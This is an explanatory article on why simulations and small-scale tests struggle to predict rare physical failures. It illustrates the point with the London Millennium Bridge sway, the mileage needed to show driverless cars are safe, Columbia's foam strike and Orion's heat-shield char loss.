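# Limits of simulation for predicting rare and unforeseen physical events in safety engineering and AI testing

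## What simulations and animations leave out, and why rare events are hard to test

A simulation computes how a system behaves over time, using equations, rules or a model learned from data. Engineers use simulations to predict how a bridge sways, how a power grid responds when a generator drops out, and how a driverless car reacts when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Simulation costs less than physical trials, puts nobody in danger, and lets an engineer repeat one test a thousand times with a single detail changed. It has a good record where the physics is well understood and someone has compared the model with measurements from similar conditions.

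A simulation computes only the physics, interactions and situations that its makers built in or that it learned from training data. Rare events provide few measurements to check it against, and it often lacks the information needed to compute events that nobody foresaw. Safety engineers therefore add physical trials, deliberate overloads and hostile reviewers, which can bring in things the modellers left out.

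### Animation, simulation and world model

In an animation, the animator chooses the course of events instead of computing it from physics. An animated car sliding on ice, for example, stops where the animator decided. An animation can explain a sequence of events that investigators have already established by other means, but it is not evidence that the sequence could happen.

An equation-based simulation of the same slide starts from the car's mass, its speed, the grip of its tyres and the laws of motion. It calculates where the car stops, and simulations are worth running because the answer may surprise even the person who wrote the program. But the answer follows entirely from the physics in the program. If the equations leave out a crust of snow that breaks under the wheels, the simulated car will never break through one.

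A world model is a learned simulator that generates what happens next, often as video, from past observations and actions. It is a neural network trained on many recordings, without hand-written equations for friction or a pedestrian's hesitation, and it continues new scenes in ways that resemble those recordings. This can capture behaviour that is hard to put into equations, such as flapping cloth or a cyclist's wobble. Because the model learns its patterns from data, it is least dependable on scenes that are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike its training data. Generated video can also look convincing while breaking physical laws.

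All of these can look the same on a screen, so viewers have to ask how the picture was made to judge how far to trust it.

### Verification, validation and the validated range

Engineers check a simulation in two ways. Verification means checking that the program computes its model correctly, for example by running it on a problem with a known exact answer. Validation means checking that the model matches reality for its intended use, by comparing its predictions with measurements.

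Validation covers only a model's intended use. Tests showing that a bridge model predicts vertical movement well don't validate its predictions of sideways movement. A model's validated range is the set of conditions in which someone has compared its predictions with measurements. Engineers are interpolating when they use the model within that range. Predictions outside it hold only if the mechanisms that dominated in the tests still dominate, and engineers can't check this with the model alone. Rare events tend to fall outside the validated range because their rarity has kept anyone from measuring them.

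### Four sources of error

The simplest mistake in a simulation is a wrong parameter. If a programmer simulates an emergency stop on a wet road from 25 metres per second (90 km/h) with a friction coefficient of 0.7, but the real coefficient is 0.4, the simulated car stops in about 46 metres and the real one in about 80. Better measurement corrects this error, and running the simulation with a range of coefficients shows how much friction affects the stopping distance.

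Another mistake is coarse resolution. A program that updates positions ten times a second moves the car 2.5 metres between updates, so the car can pass through a thin barrier without the program detecting a collision. Smaller time steps remove the error but require more computing.

A missing mechanism is a physical process that matters in reality but is absent from the model, so no choice of parameters reproduces it. For example, a film of water can lift a tyre off the road at high speed. A program that treats friction as one fixed number cannot simulate a car that grips at 15 metres per second and floats at 25, because any number chosen makes the car either grip at every speed or slide at every speed.

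Finally, the runs may leave out a situation that the program could simulate correctly. For example, the program may model the physics of a water film perfectly, but nobody has set up a run in which a burst water main floods a bend on a dry day.

More runs help with neither a missing mechanism nor a missing situation, and a line of statistics explains why. Suppose that the simulated system fails with probability p_sim and the real one with probability p_real. The failure rate over n independent runs differs from p_real by

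(p_sim − p_real) + sampling noise,

where the noise has a typical size of √(p_sim(1 − p_sim)/n). A hundred times as many runs make the noise ten times smaller. The first term does not contain n. If the model lacks the mechanism behind a failure, p_sim for that failure is zero, and a billion runs will confirm the zero with great precision. Only information from outside the simulation, such as a measurement, an accident report or an awkward question, can change the first term.

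### The London Millennium Bridge

The London Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, is a well-documented case of a missing mechanism. It is a very shallow suspension bridge, 333 metres long, with three spans. Up to 100,000 people crossed it on its opening day, 10 June 2000, with as many as 2,000 on the deck at once. Whenever the crowd was large, the deck swayed from side to side. The centre span moved about 75 millimetres at roughly one cycle per second. People held on to the balustrades, and the authorities closed the bridge two days later.

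*Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two engineers from Arup, the bridge's engineering consultancy, reports that vertical movements stayed within the limits the design had predicted. A finite element model of the centre span (which divides the structure into many small pieces), built from the designers' drawings, also comes close to the measured sideways frequencies. It puts the first two at 0.52 and 0.97 Hz, against measured values of 0.48 and 0.95 Hz. The problem was the assumed sideways load from walkers. Engineers had measured walkers' sideways push on solid floors, where it is about a tenth of the vertical push, and they expected the pushes of a crowd to mostly cancel out.

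With such a fixed push in the finite element model, one walker produces a sideways acceleration of about 0.04 m/s², far below a comfort limit of 0.31 m/s². A whole crowd walking out of step exceeds the limit, so a designer who had tried that case would have been warned. But the computed sway rises linearly with the number of people, with no threshold. Several combinations of crowd density and walking in step can be tuned to match the largest movement of the opening day, but none reproduces a bridge that barely moves as people join and then suddenly starts to sway strongly.

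That behaviour is emergent, meaning it arises from interactions among parts and does not appear when any part is tested alone. A person walking on a solid floor is steady, and so is an empty bridge. When the deck moves under people, they adjust their balance, which changes how they push on the deck and therefore how it moves.

After the closure, Arup tested walkers on moving platforms and then crowds on the bridge itself. *The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001) reported that the sideways force from walkers depends on the deck's own movement. Arup's engineers expressed this as F = k × V, where F is the average sideways force per walker, V is the deck's sideways velocity, and k is a constant. *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, a guide by the Arup engineers Low and Burnton, takes k as 300 newton-seconds per metre. With that value, when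 the deck moves sideways at 0.1 metres per second, each person pushes it with an average force of 30 newtons in the direction it is already moving.

To derive the critical number of walkers, we start with the bridge's damping. A bridge sways in modes, which are fixed shapes of movement, each with its own frequency f. For a given mode, let M be the modal mass (the bridge's effective mass in that mode), and let ζ be the damping ratio (the mode's damping as a fraction of the minimum needed to prevent oscillation). Damping resists the motion with a force of 4πζfM times the velocity.

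A walker at a point where the mode shape has height φ feels a deck velocity of φ times the mode's velocity. The walker's push works on the mode in proportion to φ as well, so the contribution is kφ² times the velocity. If N people spread out evenly over a span that bends in a sine shape, the average of φ² is one half, and together they push with ½Nk times the velocity. The net damping is therefore

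4πζfM − ½Nk,

and it reaches zero at

N = 8π·ζ·f·M/k.

A sway dies away if there are fewer walkers than this, but with more, each swing adds energy and the sway grows until people can no longer walk normally. Such a threshold is a cliff edge, a point past which slightly worse conditions cause a much worse outcome.

Engineers measured damping ratios of about 0.006 to 0.008 on the bridge after it opened. For a mode with a modal mass of 113,000 kg and a frequency of 1.03 Hz, close to that of the north span, the formula with k = 300 gives between 59 and 78 walkers at those ratios. A damping ratio of 0.01 would raise the figure to 98. Newland, in *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*, estimates that the north span can hold perhaps 700 people. To be stable with 700, the span would need a damping ratio of about 0.07, roughly ten times what it had.

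Newland, an independent adviser to the trust that funded the bridge, also describes a direct test. People walked back and forth over the undamped north span at a pace chosen to match its sideways frequency, while the organisers added more walkers in stages. The deck's acceleration rose only slightly until 166 people were walking, then increased so sharply that the test had to stop.

So the formula puts the threshold at about half the observed number or less. One reason, according to Low and Burnton, is that the instability in the tests did not always begin as soon as the crowd passed the critical number, as if walking stayed random until something, perhaps wind, set the deck moving. They advise designers to assume that a trigger will always come, which makes the formula cautious. The value of k is another weak point, because it is a single round figure for an effect that varies with frequency.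 At a damping ratio of 0.007, the north-span test implies a value nearer 120. The formula has been validated only between 0.48 and 1.03 Hz, the range the tests covered, but Low and Burnton propose using 300 for every frequency below about 1.3 Hz until someone measures more.

Arup based the repair on the formula. Raising the centre span's lowest frequency above 1.3 Hz would have required making the span at least nine times as stiff, so Arup raised the damping ratio, ζ, instead. The engineers fitted 37 viscous dampers, which work like large shock absorbers, and more than 50 tuned masses, aiming for a ratio of 0.15 to 0.20 in the sideways modes. To test the repair, 2,000 people walked over the bridge at three speeds on 30 January 2002. The accelerations were typically less than a sixth of the agreed limits, and the bridge reopened the next month.

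Arup's explanation was that chance movement of the deck leads people to fall into step with it, which strengthens the movement and draws in more people. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, argue that falling into step is a result of the growing sway, not its cause. When two walkers plant their feet at the same moment as mirror images, one pushing left and the other right with equal force, their sideways forces cancel. If the deck then shifts to the left, one walker's leg comes closer to upright and pushes less to the side, while the other's leans further over and pushes harder, in the direction of the deck's motion. The forces no longer cancel, and the difference adds to the sway although neither walker has changed step.

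To test the idea, the team simulated a bridge with up to 275 walkers, added one at a time, under three models of walking. Walkers cannot synchronise in the simplest model, do so weakly in the second, and have a strong tendency to do so in the third. In all three, the sway began to grow rapidly when the walkers' average effect had cancelled the bridge's damping. In the two models that allow synchrony, it appeared after this point. An earlier analysis with the strongly synchronising model had supported the older account, but it kept the crowd at a fixed size in each run, so it could not show whether the sway or the synchrony came first.

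Field observations support the newer account. Belykh and colleagues list about 30 bridges with this kind of sway and find little evidence of people walking in step on most of them. On Bristol's Clifton Suspension Bridge, instruments recorded two sideways modes growing at the same time, neither at the average walking frequency.

Arup's formula still holds because it rests on a measured force, whatever causes that force. The cause matters for bridges unlike those in the tests. A designer who assumes that walkers must synchronise with the sway to cause instability might consider a bridge with a frequency of 0.4 Hz safe, because hardly anyone would walk slowly enough to match it. In the newer models, such a bridge can still become unstable. But those models' predictions depend on how walkers keep their balance. In the case that the team worked through, walkers' steps reduce the sway if they balance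 relative to the moving deck and increase it if they balance relative to the fixed surroundings. Laboratory evidence gives some support to the second rule, but nobody knows what share of a real crowd follows each.

### The arithmetic of rare events

The Millennium Bridge's fault was easy to find because it appeared on the first day. Many dangerous faults appear at most once in a million uses, so a clean test record is only weak evidence that a system is safe.

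Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance equal to 5 per cent and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. The bound is about 3 per cent after a hundred trials without a failure and 0.3 per cent after a thousand.

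In recent years, the United States has had about 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Under the rule, a test fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.1 per 100 million), or about 273 million miles, without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour cover about 22 million miles a year, so they would need more than twelve years. If one death occurred, the fleet would need to drive about 430 million miles in total.

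The argument in this form comes from a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND. *Driving to Safety* concluded that driverless cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The larger figures apply when the aim is to measure a rate precisely rather than just bound it. The relative uncertainty of a count shrinks with the square root of the count, so a precise estimate of the death rate requires data on many deaths.

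| What the test should show | Deaths expected or seen | Miles needed at 1.1 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers' | 0 seen | about 273 million |
| Rate no worse than human drivers' | 1 seen | about 430 million |
| Rate known to within 20 per cent | about 96 expected | about 8.7 billion |
| Rate known to within 3 per cent | about 4,270 expected | about 390 billion |

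Kalra and Paddock inferred that test driving alone cannot show that autonomous cars are safe before they go on sale. Paddock told the trade magazine Automotive Fleet that no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million miles, and that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions. By the rule of three, 10 million miles without a death would still be consistent with a rate as high as 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. Robotaxi fleets have driven much further since then, so their operators can measure their safety record to date. But the problem returns with each new version of the software, because miles driven on the previous version count in full only if the change did not affect safety.

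The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Crashes of any severity are far more common than deaths, and one member of a mailing list for safety engineers read RAND's graph as showing that comparing crash rates would take only a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied that the miles must cover the same range of conditions that human drivers face, with the same frequency. A million miles on dry suburban streets would bound the crash rate only for those conditions.

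The bridge shows how misleading unrepresentative trials can be. Ten thousand crossings by groups of twenty would have produced no dangerous sway, and the rule of three would have put the failure rate at no more than 0.03 per cent. That bound would have been correct for groups of twenty, but it would not have applied to a crowd of 2,000, because dangerous sway begins only when the number of people reaches a threshold. Ingenia makes the same point about other footbridges, where years of good behaviour under light crowds do not show what will happen when a crowd reaches the critical number.

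A computer can simulate 273 million miles of driving. Importance sampling, a method that draws dangerous cases more often and corrects the count afterwards, can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. The resulting bound applies to the failure rate of the simulated car in simulated traffic. It applies to real roads only to the extent that the simulator includes the mechanisms and situations that kill people there.

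### Unknown hazards, stress tests and red teams

A known hazard is one that the analysts have written down, even if they cannot say how likely it is. An unknown unknown is a hazard or situation that they did not know they had left out, even if other people knew about it. In 1972 a German report had described strong sideways sway on a crowded footbridge, in 1975 someone had filmed demonstrators setting Auckland's harbour bridge swaying, and in 1993 Japanese researchers had published a detailed study of another case. None of this had reached the design codes or most practising engineers. The distinction between known hazards and unknown unknowns matters for scenario-based testing, in which engineers judge a system by its behaviour in a catalogue of described situations, run in simulation, on a track or on roads. The catalogue can include only hazards that somebody thought of or recorded, although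 statisticians can sometimes estimate how many types of situation are missing.

A stress test deliberately pushes a system beyond expected conditions, physically or on paper, to find where and how it fails. A physical stress test, such as the one on the north span, has an advantage over any simulation because the real object includes the mechanisms that a model leaves out. The organisers could discover that 166 walkers amplified a sway without first knowing why walkers do this. They did need to apply the right kind of load. The same number of sandbags would have loaded the deck just as heavily without revealing this effect, because sandbags do not adjust their balance. A stress test on paper lacks the advantage of a physical one because the people conducting it can follow only the chains of events that they can imagine or compute.

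A red team is a group of people or programs assigned to make a system, or the argument for its safety, fail. The practice comes from military exercises in which one group plays the enemy. A stress test usually increases one condition, such as the size of a crowd, while a red team may combine small disturbances that are harmless on their own. A program that searches a simulator for failures can try millions of combinations, but it finds only failures that the simulator can produce. People can also look for flaws in the model itself. At the Millennium Bridge, a red team could usefully have asked whether anyone had measured the sideways push of a person walking on a moving floor.

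## Spacecraft heat protection: Columbia's foam strike and Orion's char loss

A spacecraft returning to Earth slows down by pushing against the air, which heats its surface to thousands of degrees. No laboratory can reproduce the speed, heat and size of a real re-entry together, and too few spacecraft return for a clean record to be strong evidence of safety. Engineers therefore rely on models checked against tests on small pieces of material. Such models gave NASA poor guidance about heat protection in two cases. The space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 with seven astronauts on board, and the uncrewed Orion capsule returned from the Moon in 2022 with chunks missing from its heat shield.

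### The Crater model

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a block of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank. The foam was so light that the air slowed it almost at once, and the shuttle's left wing hit it at about 775 feet per second (236 metres per second), opening a breach in the wing's front edge. On 1 February, during re-entry, hot gas entered through the breach and destroyed the wing from inside.

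Engineers spotted the strike on film the day after launch. Analysts at Boeing, a shuttle contractor, used the film to estimate that the debris measured either 20 by 20 by 2 inches or 20 by 16 by 6 inches and hit at about 750 feet per second, at an angle below 20 degrees. In a chapter of its report reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later judged these estimates remarkably accurate, so the damage analysis started from good inputs.

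For that analysis, the Boeing team used Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris will dig into the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. Engineers had calibrated the formula with impact tests using foam, ice and metal. It suited debris of about 3 cubic inches, slightly more than the volume of a golf ball. They normally used it before a launch to decide whether small debris, such as ice on the fuel tank, was a threat, and nobody had used it for a shuttle already in orbit.

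The larger of Boeing's two estimates gives a volume of 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times that of a test piece. The board's best estimate was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times. Both figures are far outside Crater's validated range.

A made-up example shows how quickly such an extrapolation can go wrong. Suppose that the depth of the pit grows as some power of the debris volume, and that the fitted exponent is wrong by 0.1. Between test pieces that differ threefold in volume, the error is a factor of 3^0.1, or about 1.12, which the scatter in the measurements could easily hide. At 400 times the volume, the error is a factor of 400^0.1, or about 1.8. The formula would then give a depth either nearly twice the real one or little more than half of it, and no one could tell which from the small tests. Even this calculation assumes that a large block damages a tile in the same way as a small one.

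### Why engineers discounted the prediction

Crater predicted a pit deeper than the tile. If that was right, the foam had exposed the shuttle's aluminium frame, and re-entry could burn through it. The Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers, discounted the result for two reasons.

The team discounted Crater's damage prediction for two reasons. First, Crater had predicted deeper pits in calibration tests than the engineers measured, so they called it conservative, meaning that it tends to overestimate damage. Second, Crater's equation ignores that the lower part of each tile is denser and much stronger than the fragile outer part. The team concluded that the foam had not gone all the way through the tiles.

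The argument about the dense layer has some merit, since a formula that leaves out a strong layer will tend to overstate the depth. But the team had no test of whether the layer would stop a block of this size. The argument that the formula is conservative is weaker, because a bias seen in small tests need not persist in large ones. In the example above, if the formula overstates the depth by 20 per cent at 3 cubic inches and its exponent is 0.1 too low, it will understate the depth by about a third at 1,200 cubic inches.

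The front edge of the wing was made of reinforced carbon-carbon panels instead of tiles. This hard composite withstands higher temperatures. The team had another formula like Crater for these panels. Engineers had calibrated it in 1984 by firing ice at panels, because they then considered ice the only realistic threat. The formula predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at any angle above 15 degrees. A separate analysis of the foam's path identified 15 regions it might have struck. Only one was on the panels, and the impact angle there was 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that it would not penetrate a panel at that angle. Some of the engineers were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

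Both formulas had given alarming answers, and engineers used their judgement to overrule them. A photograph of the wing could have settled the matter better than another calculation. Engineers asked three times for images of Columbia in orbit, but managers declined to obtain them. Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, a compilation of the board's conclusions, reports that managers required engineers to prove that the strike had made the flight unsafe, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe. The analyst who ran Crater had little experience with it, and the contractor's heat protection specialists did not actively help interpret the results. Yet the board also found that the information available during the flight was enough to work out how the foam had affected the tiles and panels.

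### Firing foam at a wing

After the accident, the board and NASA had engineers at the Southwest Research Institute in San Antonio fire blocks of foam from a gas gun at parts of a shuttle wing. In June 2003, a block of about 1.7 pounds fired at 523.7 miles per hour visibly cracked a panel (Harwood, 2003, *Foam impact cracks wing leading edge panel*) and shifted it by about a tenth of an inch (Los Angeles Times, 2003). This supported the idea that foam had caused the accident, but the damage was much less severe than the breach that destroyed Columbia.

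The engineers fired the seventh and last shot in July. The block weighed 1.67 pounds (0.76 kilograms), the mass that the board thought best represented the real debris, and travelled at 775 feet per second. It carried about 21 kilojoules, as much as a one-tonne car moving at 23 kilometres per hour, and blew a hole of 16 by 17 inches (about 41 by 43 centimetres) in the panel. The crowd gasped, and the impact knocked a lens off one of the cameras, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Foam called ‘smoking gun’ in space shuttle disaster*.

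One shot had cracked a panel, while another of almost the same mass and speed had left a gaping hole. The board explained that a panel's response varies greatly with the point of impact, the block's orientation and the panel's properties, which makes damage hard to predict by analysis. It found NASA's tools, including Crater, inadequate for evaluating debris damage to the shuttle's heat protection. The board also hired the Southwest Research Institute to model the impact independently of NASA's investigators (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003, vol. 2).

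The July shot proved that foam could break a panel open, but it did not reproduce Columbia's damage exactly. James Hallock, a member of the board, told Spaceflight Now that the real breach was probably 6 to 10 inches wide, because a larger one would have let in too much heat early in re-entry. The accident did not confirm Crater's figure for the depth of the pit either, because that figure was for tiles and the breach was in a carbon panel. Crater's result was still a good reason to look at the wing.

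The board found that engineers had also relied on extrapolation to certify the same shuttle's bolt catchers, which catch fragments when the booster rockets separate. They had extended an analysis of similar but not identical parts and had not tested the hardware that flew. Tests that the board ordered on a small sample showed that the catchers lacked the required safety margin of 1.4.

### How Orion's shield works

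Orion is the capsule of NASA's Artemis programme, which aims to return astronauts to the Moon. Its first flight around the Moon, Artemis I, carried no crew and ended on 11 December 2022. The capsule entered the atmosphere at nearly 25,000 miles per hour. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General (2024), the agency's internal auditor, that is about 40 per cent faster than a capsule returning from the International Space Station. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so Orion has to shed about twice as much energy per kilogram.

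The heat shield on the capsule's blunt end is 16.5 feet (5 metres) wide. It consists of 186 blocks of Avcoat, each about 1.5 inches thick. Avcoat protects the capsule by ablation, which means that it wears away and carries heat off with it. The process has several steps:

1. The heat breaks down the outer Avcoat chemically, a reaction known as pyrolysis.
2. Pyrolysis releases gas and leaves behind a charred layer.
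3. The gas seeps out through pores in the char.
4. The surface of the char erodes, and pyrolysis moves gradually inwards, while the Avcoat underneath stays intact.

The third step depends on permeability, a measure of how easily gas passes through a material. Darcy's law, the standard rule for slow flow through porous materials, gives the approximate pressure difference needed to push gas through a layer:

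Δp = μqL/K,

where μ is the viscosity of the gas, q is the flow through each unit of area, L is the thickness of the layer and K is its permeability. If K falls by a factor of a thousand and the hot material goes on producing gas at the same rate, the pressure needed to expel the gas rises a thousandfold. Long before it gets there, a weak material will crack.

### The skip entry

Artemis I returned by a skip entry, in which the capsule dipped into the upper atmosphere, used its lift to climb out again, and then made its final descent. This lengthens the flight after the capsule first enters the atmosphere, so it can reach a landing area with better weather.

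In December 2024 NASA explained what this did to the shield. During the first dip, strong heating formed a permeable char that let gas escape. As the capsule climbed, the heating weakened and the char formed more slowly, but the layers beneath were still hot enough to produce gas. Most of the Avcoat was impermeable until it charred, so the gas was trapped and its pressure cracked the material. The cracks and pockets were already there when the capsule came down again, and pieces broke off as the shield reheated, according to an engineer quoted in Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry*.

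Inspectors found more than 100 places where pieces of the heat shield had broken away, leaving some cavities over an inch deep. The cabin still stayed in the mid-70s Fahrenheit, about 24°C. The composite structure beneath the shield can withstand 500°F (260°C), and sensors there recorded no more than 160°F (71°C), according to Berger (2026), in *Is Orion’s heat shield really safe?*. The Inspector General's auditors found no sign that any of the pieces had hit the capsule, but judged them large and numerous enough to have made a parachute fail.

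Before the flight, NASA tested Avcoat for the skip entry in arc jets, wind tunnels in which an electric arc heats the gas that flows over a sample. The tests used much higher heating rates than the capsule experienced in flight. At those higher rates, a permeable char formed as expected and released the pressure, so the samples ablated normally.

The dangerous conditions occurred at intermediate heating rates, when the inner layers were hot enough to make gas but the surface was not hot enough to form a char that would release it. The extra heat in the laboratory did not reproduce these conditions. A hotter test would have been stricter if the damage had grown steadily with the heating rate.

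The designers of the Apollo capsules already knew in the 1960s that Avcoat had to be permeable, and their capsules flew skip entries without this damage. Scientific American describes Apollo's shield as a honeycomb of more than 360,000 cells, each filled with Avcoat, whereas Orion's has fewer than 200 large blocks. The makers of Orion's shield had also changed the Avcoat recipe slightly, which affected its permeability.

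A more recent arc-jet test, in 2019, also produced hints of the later char loss. NASA officials told a meeting in January 2026 that the finding was ambiguous and had not raised a serious alarm at the time.

### Finding the cause

Orion's investigators had far better evidence than Columbia's engineers had during the shuttle's flight, because they could examine the damaged shield after it returned. It carried pressure sensors, strain gauges and thermometers at several depths, which recorded temperatures inside the Avcoat and provided clues to when the pieces broke off. Technicians at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center removed about 200 samples from the shield.

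Some patches of Orion's heat shield were permeable from the start, and none of these cracked or lost char. They had been through the same flight as the rest of the shield, so the team could compare the two. Amit Kshatriya, a senior NASA official, said the importance of permeability became clear only when the team looked at the undamaged areas, The Space Review reported.

The team then deliberately compared the two by heating a test block with one permeable half and one impermeable half in an arc jet at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. The result supported their explanation. They ran 121 tests in eight campaigns. In May 2024 the Inspector General's auditors noted that engineers had recreated the char loss in early tests but could not match the exact response of the material or the flight environment. After improvements to the arc-jet facility, later tests matched the heating measured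 in flight more closely, and the impermeable Avcoat cracked.

This is good evidence that trapped gas can crack Avcoat under those conditions. It is less conclusive about a whole shield, because NASA had used Artemis I data both to find the explanation and to adjust the models that incorporated it. The first independent flight test of those models would be Artemis II, which would carry four people.

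### The decision to keep the shield

NASA had already fitted the Artemis II shield when the investigation ended, and replacing it would have delayed the mission by 18 months or more. Its leaders considered keeping Artemis II in low Earth orbit, sending another uncrewed capsule around the Moon, or using the capsule meant for Artemis III, whose Avcoat was more permeable. In December 2024 they decided to keep the existing shield and change the re-entry path.

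According to *Artemis II's last test* (Krishna, 2026), the shield was even less permeable than the one on Artemis I because NASA had wanted to make it easier to check the bonds between the shield and the capsule.

The new path was steeper, with a much smaller climb between the dips, and cut the time under heating from 14 minutes to 8. The first two and a half minutes were much the same as on Artemis I, but the heating would be somewhat stronger for the next couple of minutes. According to NASA, the stronger heating should help because it keeps the char permeable. The new path also reduced the distance the capsule could fly after meeting the atmosphere from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775, which left less room to avoid bad weather.

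The Inspector General's office had warned that a new path could make the char loss worse or introduce failures that nobody had seen. It said that without understanding these effects, NASA would find it hard to show that the change made the crew safer.

NASA's engineers therefore also prepared an argument that did not depend on predicting cracks correctly. They assumed that large sections of the shield would fail completely, and exposed the composite material underneath to intense heat for 10 seconds to 10 minutes, longer than the heating Artemis II would undergo. They informally called this "what if we're wrong" testing. They concluded from the results that the structure would hold, the crew would survive and the capsule would still be watertight when it landed in the ocean.

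### Camarda's objections

The best-known critic of the decision was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had worked on heat protection for two decades and had flown on the first shuttle mission after Columbia. NASA invited him to a review meeting on 8 January 2026 and let him read some of the technical documents the day before. He set out his case afterwards in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (Camarda, 2026).

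He mainly criticized the Crack Indicator Tool, the model NASA used to judge when Avcoat would crack. By his account, engineers had calibrated it with flat samples 4 to 6 inches across, and it assumes heat flows in only one direction. It flags conditions in which a crack might start, but it does not compute how the crack grows or when a chunk breaks off. In a real shield, a crack changes the permeability, which changes the pressure, which drives the crack further.

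Camarda added that the permeability of Avcoat varies by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, even within a single block. By Darcy's law, the pressure needed for a given flow of gas varies by the same factor, so a calculation with average values could miss the places where cracks begin. He also said that absorbed moisture can crack uncharred Avcoat at only about 400°F. The tool did not include moisture, although the shield could absorb it while the rocket stood on the launch pad in Florida.

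NASA sometimes supports such decisions with Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. Camarda rightly objected that this gives false confidence when the equations are wrong, since more runs do not correct them. His examples are less convincing. NASA had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that foam from one part of the shuttle's tank would kill the crew. On Camarda's own flight, foam from that part came off and narrowly missed the wing. The near miss is a reason to doubt the estimate but does not refute it, because the estimate was for a fatal strike and the foam missed.

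His most specific objection was about timing. He wrote that a chart in a report by the NASA Engineering and Safety Center showed that 40 to 45 per cent of the medium and large chunks had come off in the first 240 seconds, during the first pulse of heating. Gas that built up between the dips could not have caused these losses. He concluded that a different path would do little to prevent char loss on Artemis II, although NASA had not shown him the new path at the meeting. The two paths are similar for the first two and a half minutes, which gives his point some support.

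Camarda saw the same habits as in 2003, when engineers had relied on Crater and called it conservative. He overstated one part of the parallel, saying the foam was more than 6,000 times the size of the test pieces, when the board's estimate was 400 times. The comparison with Orion also depends on whether the whole shield or a single block is the relevant scale. The shield is 33 to 50 times as wide as the samples he described, but an average block is only about 13 inches across, and NASA had also tested full-size blocks in an arc jet. Those tests were close to the right scale if cracks start and grow inside single blocks, but they would not reveal whether vibration, curvature or air pressure across the whole shield affects the cracks, as Camarda argued.

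NASA based its answer on the arc-jet results, the wide temperature margin on Artemis I and the tests of the bare structure. Jared Isaacman, who had become the agency's administrator in December 2025, expressed full confidence in the shield. The structural tests were NASA's best reply to Camarda because they addressed what would happen if the crack model was wrong, though he called them a desperate last argument. Like the arc-jet tests, they used pieces of material on the ground, and they did not address debris hitting a parachute.

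### Independent reviewers as a red team

Before the flight, NASA had also asked outsiders to find faults in its safety argument, as a red team does. In the spring of 2024 it set up an independent review team under Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director and a member of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Paul Hill Leading IRB on Orion’s Heat Shield* reported. The team reviewed the investigation for three months and agreed with NASA about the cause. Hill later said that the depth of the testing and the openness of NASA's engineers had convinced the reviewers, according to *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision*, a reprinted Ars Technica article.

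Camarda did not consider the review independent. He wrote that many members had ties to NASA, that the team had no money for its own tests or analyses, and that its leader had told members early on that the report would contain no dissenting opinions. NASA then published the report with large parts blacked out, so outsiders could not check how the reviewers had reached their view. If his description is right, the team's agreement shows that the members found NASA's evidence persuasive, but not that they had tried hard to produce contrary evidence.

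Danny Olivas's experience is more informative. NASA asked Olivas, another former astronaut and a materials engineer, to look over its work in late 2023, and he saw the data as they came in. He sat in on the review team's meetings and still had doubts when the review finished, including about the char lost early in re-entry. In late 2025 he said he would be reluctant to fly on Orion. Since the review, NASA's engineers had worked on some of the questions it left open, and they took him through the results. He told Krishna that he had been free to see anything he wanted and to have independent tests done.

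After the January meeting, Olivas said he would fly. He still agreed with Camarda that NASA lacked a complete physical account of the damage, but the analysis of a lost block had persuaded him that the crew would survive. Because he had started as a sceptic and could ask for tests, his change of mind is stronger evidence than the review team's agreement. Camarda, who had one day with the documents and no chance to present his case, remained opposed.

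Columbia's engineers had no such critics. Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam, but the board described them as passive. Victor Glover, the pilot of Artemis II, gave the critics of that mission some credit, saying that their prodding had made the team work more carefully.

### The Artemis II result

Artemis II took off on 1 April 2026 and landed in the Pacific on 10 April. In its first assessment, NASA (2026) reported that instances of char loss were much fewer and smaller than on Artemis I, and consistent with the arc-jet tests. According to *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire*, commander Reid Wiseman saw a little char loss at the shield's shoulder, where it meets the cone of the capsule.

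In the detailed review on 15 October, NASA (2026) confirmed that the shield had performed as expected. Inspectors had counted nine places with char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to Lausson's *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes* (2026) and other news reports. Weeks before the review, Hill had told a safety panel meeting that the condition of the shield was "highly satisfying", according to an Ars Technica report reprinted in *Raumfahrt* (2026).

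Other predictions for the flight were very accurate. The capsule entered the atmosphere within one mile per hour of the predicted speed, an error of less than 0.005 per cent, and landed 2.9 miles from its target. Models of a capsule's motion through space could be this precise, even while the shield's behaviour was in dispute, because they rest on well-known laws and a long record of measurements.

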